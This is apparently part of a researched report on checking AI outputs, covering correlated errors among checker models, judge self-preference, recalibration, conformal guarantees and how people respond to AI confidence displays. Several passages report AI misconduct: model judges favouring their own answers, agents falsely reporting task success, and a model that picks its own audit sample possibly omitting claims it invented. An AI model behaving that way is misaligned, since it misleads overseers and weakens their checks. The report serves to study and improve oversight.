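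A model can be partial even though it has no salary or reputation at stake. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names would do little to reduce this preference, since it was slightly weaker when the judges could see them.

Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies in which judges favored models from their own family. It also warns that simple comparisons can make a judge look biased when its family's answers are in fact better.

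### Errors that two checkers share

Even a checker with no bias towards the author may make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of wrong claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of wrong claims get past both (10% × 10%). If the second classifier misses 60% of the wrong claims that the first one missed, 6% get past both (10% × 60%).

The first classifier misses 100 of 1,000 wrong claims. An independent second check would reduce that to 10, but the correlated one leaves 60. Someone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of six.

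Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the classifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of wrong claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

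Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 open models. They had each model judge the same true and false statements, and also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal activity. With the classifiers, the second reader shared 57% to 61% of the better reader's errors on average, so the 60% in the example is realistic. However, these readers had error rates above 10%, and the share varied a lot between pairs.

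With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them). With the other type, that share was slightly higher across families. The checkers' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a task close to source checking: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

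effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2.6. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. In the example where each classifier misses 10% of wrong claims, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that both miss the same 4.5%.

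The same pattern appears in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user without the answers wouldn't know which one to believe. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

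*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A more accurate model can still be the better checker because it makes fewer errors, but its agreement with another accurate model is weaker evidence than their accuracy scores suggest.

A checker's overall accuracy, like that of the model's own labels, can hide the errors it lets through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the checker accepts errors the model actually makes, and notes that a checker helps most when it reads evidence the model did not use.

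### Cost, missing evidence and wrong sources

The objection that outside checks cost too much applies most obviously to human review. Huang and colleagues note that a single difficult claim can take hours to check and a report may contain hundreds. Receipts and rules avoid this expense for claims about tool results, quotations and numbers. *VetScore* (2026), which tests answers to veterinary questions, combines designs to save money. A program first looks for each quotation in the cited source, and a model examines only the quotations the program can't find. A firm can also check only some of the claims, but it then has to decide how to choose them.

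Simple programs can sometimes outperform model judges. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words that agents used, and it detected false reports of success with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks, 3,300 times faster than a model judge. But someone first had to establish the outcomes of the runs it was trained on. It also relies on the agent's wording, which may change with the next model.

Some claims have no outside evidence. Nobody can look up whether leaving the contract will damage the relationship, or which facts a model really used to infer an address. None of the four designs solves this, so the accurate label is "unknown". That label doesn't mean "probably false", since claims with no evidence from tools were still right 71.2% of the time in the test of *Tool Receipts*.

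An outside source can be wrong. Receipts don't catch this, because a faithful report of bad data passes every check. In the NabaOS test, 1.3% of "fully verified" claims were false, mostly for this reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), seven models reviewed answers that cited clauses a newer version had replaced. An accurate record of each clause's status helped six of them find the fault for the right reason, but the paper also shows that a faulty record can make a checker worse.

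The researchers then deleted some of the links between old clauses and their replacements. On the affected clauses, five of the six judges with results did worse than they had with no record, and one fell from 41% to 7%. Each judge had only six to nine such clauses, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. But it seems clear that judges that would otherwise have found the newer text relied on a record that showed nothing wrong. The best remedy is to require a second source with a separate origin, and a human reviewer is the most likely to notice that the two disagree.

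Checkers can also reject true claims because the claims are unfamiliar. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked three models to judge whether citations were real. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations but on only 32.7% of 52 real papers. Those 52 papers were unusually hard, since an earlier round of labeling had mistaken them for fakes. Adding more models would probably have repeated the mistake, but searching a publication database could correct it.

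A database search can miss a real paper because the database may not include it. If the only labels are "real" and "fake", the checker has to call such a paper fake. Adding a third label, "unknown", lets the firm send the citation to a person, who may find the paper on its author's website.

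## Using self-reports to decide what to check

A firm with 1,000 claims and time to check only 300 can use a model's uncertainty labels to choose which ones to check. The labels can help with this even if the model's stated confidence is no reason to accept a claim, because the outside check still determines whether the claim is right. If the model labels a correct claim as uncertain, the firm does one unnecessary check. The bigger risk is that the firm will be tempted to skip wrong claims that the model didn't label as uncertain.

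### Checking the doubtful claims first

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, and the model flags 200 claims as doubtful, including 60 of the wrong ones.

| Group | Claims | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as doubtful | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Checking the 200 flagged claims finds 60 errors, while checking 200 random claims would find about 20. The flags in this example have an AUROC of 0.72, close to the 0.714 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's ranking of the open conjectures, so the example doesn't assume unusually accurate flags.

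If the model gives percentages instead of flags, the firm can start with the claims that have the lowest confidence and work upward until time runs out. It should also consider what each error would cost. A 30% chance of a $100 mistake has an expected cost of $30, and a 5% chance of a $10,000 mistake has an expected cost of $500. The firm may therefore want to check a confident claim about the notice period before a doubtful one about the supplier's phone number.

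After the firm corrects the 60 errors, 40 remain among the 800 unflagged claims, an error rate of 5%. But the firm doesn't know this, because it hasn't checked any of those claims.

### Sampling the confident claims

The firm would find the same 60 errors in the flagged claims whether the 800 unflagged claims contained 0, 40 or 160 errors. To tell these cases apart, it has to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. The table shows what it would find in a sample of 100.

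| Wrong claims among the 800 | Errors found in flagged claims | Errors expected in the sample | Chance that the sample finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 60 | 1 | 34% |
| 40 | 60 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 160 | 60 | 20 | Almost zero |

If 40 of the 800 are wrong, the firm will find about five errors in the 100 it checks, and will almost always find at least one. If it finds five, it can estimate an error rate of 5% and be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 10%.

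The random sample produces the control evidence. Its result would be just as sound if the flags were useless, or if the model were most confident when it was wrong, as Mason and Anand's small models were. The sample also lets the firm measure how good the flags are. It provides the estimate of 40 unflagged errors, which the firm needs to add to the 60 flagged ones to work out that the model flagged about 60% of its errors.

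After 300 checks, the firm has corrected about 65 errors, and about 35 remain. If it had instead chosen all 300 checks at random from the whole set, it would have estimated the overall error rate more precisely, but it would have found about 30 errors and left about 70.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if 8 of the 800 claims were wrong, the sample would contain no errors about a third of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes up to 299 checks without an error. The firm also has to draw the sample itself, because if the model picked the claims, it could leave out ones it had invented.

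### Recalibrating on checked cases

A rule such as "send anything below 80% to a person" requires accurate percentages, though ranking claims by stated confidence does not. Recalibration replaces each stated percentage with one based on how often checked answers at that confidence were right. If 70% of the answers the model gave at 90% were right, recalibration changes 90% to 70%.

With few checked cases, it is safer to fit a simple formula to all of them together. One common choice, Platt scaling, works on the odds:

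corrected odds = k × (stated odds)ᵃ

The firm picks the values of k and a that best fit the checked cases. A simpler method, temperature scaling, fixes k at 1 and adjusts only a. For example, if a is one half, a stated confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, is corrected to 3 to 1, or 75%. But no positive value of a can bring 9 to 1 below even odds, so temperature scaling can't correct a model whose answers are right only a quarter of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Platt scaling also adjusts k, so it can make this correction by setting a to 1 and k to 1/27, which turns 9 to 1 into 1 to 3, or 25%.

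Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested both methods on eleven small open models. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include common misconceptions. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

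Despite that near-perfect ECE, the model's confidence was of little use for finding errors. Its AUROC was 0.516, so a reader could learn little more from the corrected numbers than that about a quarter of the model's answers were right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a similar outcome across nine data sets. Recalibration often cut a version of ECE from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but left what the paper calls "right but uninformative confidence".

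If a is positive, neither formula changes the ranking, so a firm with time to check 200 claims would choose the same 200 with or without the correction.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

In selective answering, a system returns only answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. A firm using such a system can use checked cases to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee.

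Shen used 200 checked questions for each combination of model and test. For each possible threshold, Shen counted the answers at or above it and the errors among them, then calculated an upper limit on the true error rate. The procedure selects the lowest threshold whose limit is within the target error rate. If no threshold qualifies, a person has to handle every question.

For instance, suppose 100 of the checked answers are above a threshold and five are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 10.2%, so the threshold fails a 10% target. With four errors, the limit is 8.9% and the threshold passes. Trying many thresholds gives more chances for one to pass by luck, so Shen's procedure requires stronger evidence when more thresholds are tried.

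With a target of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations had a threshold that passed.

| Model and test | Wrong overall | Answered without a person | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On the science questions, both models met the target mainly because they were accurate. Stated confidence helped substantially only in the third case, where the error rate fell by a third but a person had to answer more than half the questions. No combination met a 10% target. These are small, older models, and a better ranking or more checked cases would allow stricter targets.

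Conformal methods are a family of techniques that give similar guarantees without assumptions about how the model works or what its confidence means. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, apply one of them, conformal risk control, to decide whether to release a model's answer, withhold it or pass it on for review. In its simplest form, the method takes n checked cases and a target α, and finds the lowest threshold at which:

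(answers both accepted and wrong + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next answer being wrong. With 200 checked cases and a target of 5%, up to nine answers can be both accepted and wrong, since (9 + 1) ÷ 201 is just under 5%.

This guarantee limits wrong accepted answers to 5% of all answers, including those the system rejects, on average over many repetitions of the procedure. If the system accepts only half of its answers, up to 10% of the accepted ones could be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) argues that users need a guarantee about the answers they receive. Like Shen, it uses an upper limit on the error rate among those answers.

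A system can also make an answer vaguer instead of withholding it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a conformal method by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) that selects the most specific version of a claim that still meets the guarantee. For the contract, such a system might replace "60 days' notice" with "between one and three months' notice". The vaguer answer is more likely to be right, but it wouldn't help a manager who needs the date.

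However good the method, meeting a target requires withholding a minimum share of answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for it:

share withheld ≥ (overall error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

If 24% of a system's answers are wrong, it must withhold at least 15.6% of them to reduce the error rate among the rest to 10%. That minimum is enough only if every withheld answer is wrong. In the example of 1,000 claims, reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% would require withholding at least 53 claims. Withholding the claims the model flagged reduces it to 5% but removes 200 claims, nearly four times the minimum.

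### When new cases differ from the checked ones

Recalibration and selective answering both assume that new cases resemble the checked ones. Conformal methods require the cases to be "exchangeable", meaning that any ordering of the checked and new cases is equally likely. If the checked cases are last year's office leases and the new ones are this year's supply contracts, they probably don't meet that condition.

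To test what happens when a firm ignores this, Shen took thresholds set for a 20% error rate on the science questions and applied them to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded the target error rate, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 96% of the questions without referring them to a person, and about half of those answers were wrong.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran a larger test with 13 models that judged whether another model's answers were correct and stated a probability for each. They ran 1,176 transfers, each applying a correction fitted on one kind of task, such as school mathematics, to another, such as summarizing conversations. For comparison, they fitted corrections on just 16 checked answers from the new task. In the main set of 448 transfers, they counted how often a correction gave a worse Brier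 score than no correction.

| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Worse in 34% of cases | Worse in 12% |
| Temperature scaling | Worse in 13% of cases | Worse in 9% |

Checking a few answers from the new task helped Platt scaling much more than temperature scaling, for which any difference could easily be chance. Temperature scaling improved the scores on average even when the correction came from another task. But a correction from another task may do more harm to better models. For four newer judges whose uncorrected probabilities were more accurate, Platt scaling from another task made the score worse 55% of the time.

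A model's stated confidence can become misleading without any change in its overall accuracy, so a firm that monitors only accuracy can miss the problem. Afrin and Shihab give a simple example. Suppose a model states 75% confidence for half its answers and 25% for the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. On a new task it states the same percentages, but the answers at 75% are now right only 25% of the time and those at 25% are right 75% of the time. Overall accuracy is 50% on both tasks.

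A fresh random sample of confident answers would show the change, so the firm needs to keep sampling current work after it sets a threshold.

### A screening question and five repeated answers

The firm can also replace stated confidence with something else it can observe. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a two-step method. The user first turns off web search and asks the model a simple question about the topic. If the model can't answer, the user shouldn't rely on it for that topic. If it can, the user turns search back on and asks the real question five times in separate conversations. The more the answers vary, the less the user should trust them.

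The author, an engineering leader who says they are not an AI researcher, tested the procedure with 640 questions about eight sports leagues. Half asked four models for a league's total playing time in a season, and half were screening questions about the winning score in a final. Stated confidence explained 2% of the variation in accuracy. The stability of the five answers explained 94%, and 99.5% after the author removed cases where the model declined to answer the screening question.

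The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the author calculated accuracy and stability from the same five answers. If four answers are right and one is too high, the error lowers both measures, and stability falls about twice as far as accuracy. Accuracy and stability will therefore lie close to a straight line whenever most answers are right and the rest are scattered. A user can't tell from the answers alone whether most are right.

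Stable answers can also be wrong. In some cases, a model lacked information about how many games a league had played and consistently guessed too high. The screening question removed the worst of these cases, but it may not do so elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash answered every screening question within its training period, even for leagues it consistently got wrong, so the screen would never have excluded it. The author developed the procedure on half the data and tested it on the other half, but both halves covered the same eight leagues. The post describes the work as exploratory.

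For a firm, disagreement between repeated answers is a good reason to check a claim. Agreement isn't a good reason to skip the check.

### Assumptions that only the model can report

Two answers in the LessWrong test were wrong because the models calculated total game time in the National Football League, which includes breaks, when the post's author had asked for playing time. Neither a percentage nor a stability score could explain this mistake, but it was clear from the text of the replies.

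A similar assumption could affect the contract answer. Suppose the model adds, "I assumed that the 60 days start when the supplier receives the letter." Someone who checked only the length of the notice period would confirm the 60 days and might never ask when they begin. The firm can check this assumption against the contract without having to verify that the model relied on it, which would be hard.

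Asking a model to list its assumptions is useful in much the same way as an auditor asking managers for written representations. The answer may reveal something that nobody had thought to check. But a model can leave out an assumption or fail to identify one it made, so a short list doesn't justify checking less.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

Using a model's stated confidence to decide what to check relies on someone acting sensibly on that confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students solved problems with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. The experiments measured how often students found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

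The first comparison used visual puzzles, with 20 students in each group. Students who saw a written explanation from a language model recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and presented fluent explanations as a cause of overreliance. The revised version, from August 2026, reports no statistically significant difference in recovery among the four AI-assisted groups (p = 0.055). Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among them either.

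The 37.5% also isn't evidence about self-reports, because those probabilities came from a vision network built for such puzzles, not from a language model's statement about its own answer.

Cohen and colleagues tested stated confidence in another experiment, which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and, for one group, its confidence in each option.

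| What students saw | Right overall | Recovered from AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and stated confidence | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Stated confidence didn't improve overall accuracy, and students who saw it scored below the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. ChatGPT-5 often stated very high confidence in wrong answers, so the numbers did little to help students spot errors. The AI's explanations helped much more here than with the puzzles, perhaps because students could compare a verbal argument with the text of the question.

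Information about past performance on similar cases may be more useful. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups had help from a conventional prediction program that was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
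| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later account by some of the same researchers, recommends showing performance on similar past cases and says this is especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The original results don't support this well. People shown the program's confidence score did slightly better overall than those shown similar cases, and both displays made people more likely to accept confident errors than seeing the prediction alone did. The odds of accepting such an error were about 1.9 times as high with similar cases and 2.8 times as high with the confidence score. Both displays made people less likely to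 accept wrong predictions when the program's confidence was low.

People often don't notice that an AI is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of those working with an overconfident AI recognized the problem. The group as a whole wrongly relied on the AI 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI was well calibrated.

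People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people predicted from an AI's displayed confidence whether its answer was correct, and were told the result each time. Over 50 rounds, the accuracy of their predictions about an overconfident AI rose from 55% to 87%. But when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. The task was much easier than real work, because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

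Recalibrating the display doesn't necessarily make people better judges either. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated the chance that images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. After practicing with a highly accurate AI, they made estimates without it. Their calibration improved only if the AI had shown overly cautious probabilities, which seem to have made people's own estimates less extreme. It didn't improve when the same AI's predictions were shown with well-calibrated probabilities.

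A firm can avoid some of these problems by having a program apply the threshold. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the visual puzzle study would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 points ahead of the second, and had used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy was 60.5% when students used the probabilities themselves. The 69.5% figure was calculated from the answers of 20 students, not measured in a separate trial.

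Reviewers checking the random sample of confident claims shouldn't see the model's confidence until they have recorded a verdict, because it could influence the check meant to test it. If a displayed "98%" led a reviewer to miss two of the five errors in the sample, the firm would estimate an error rate of 3% instead of 5%.
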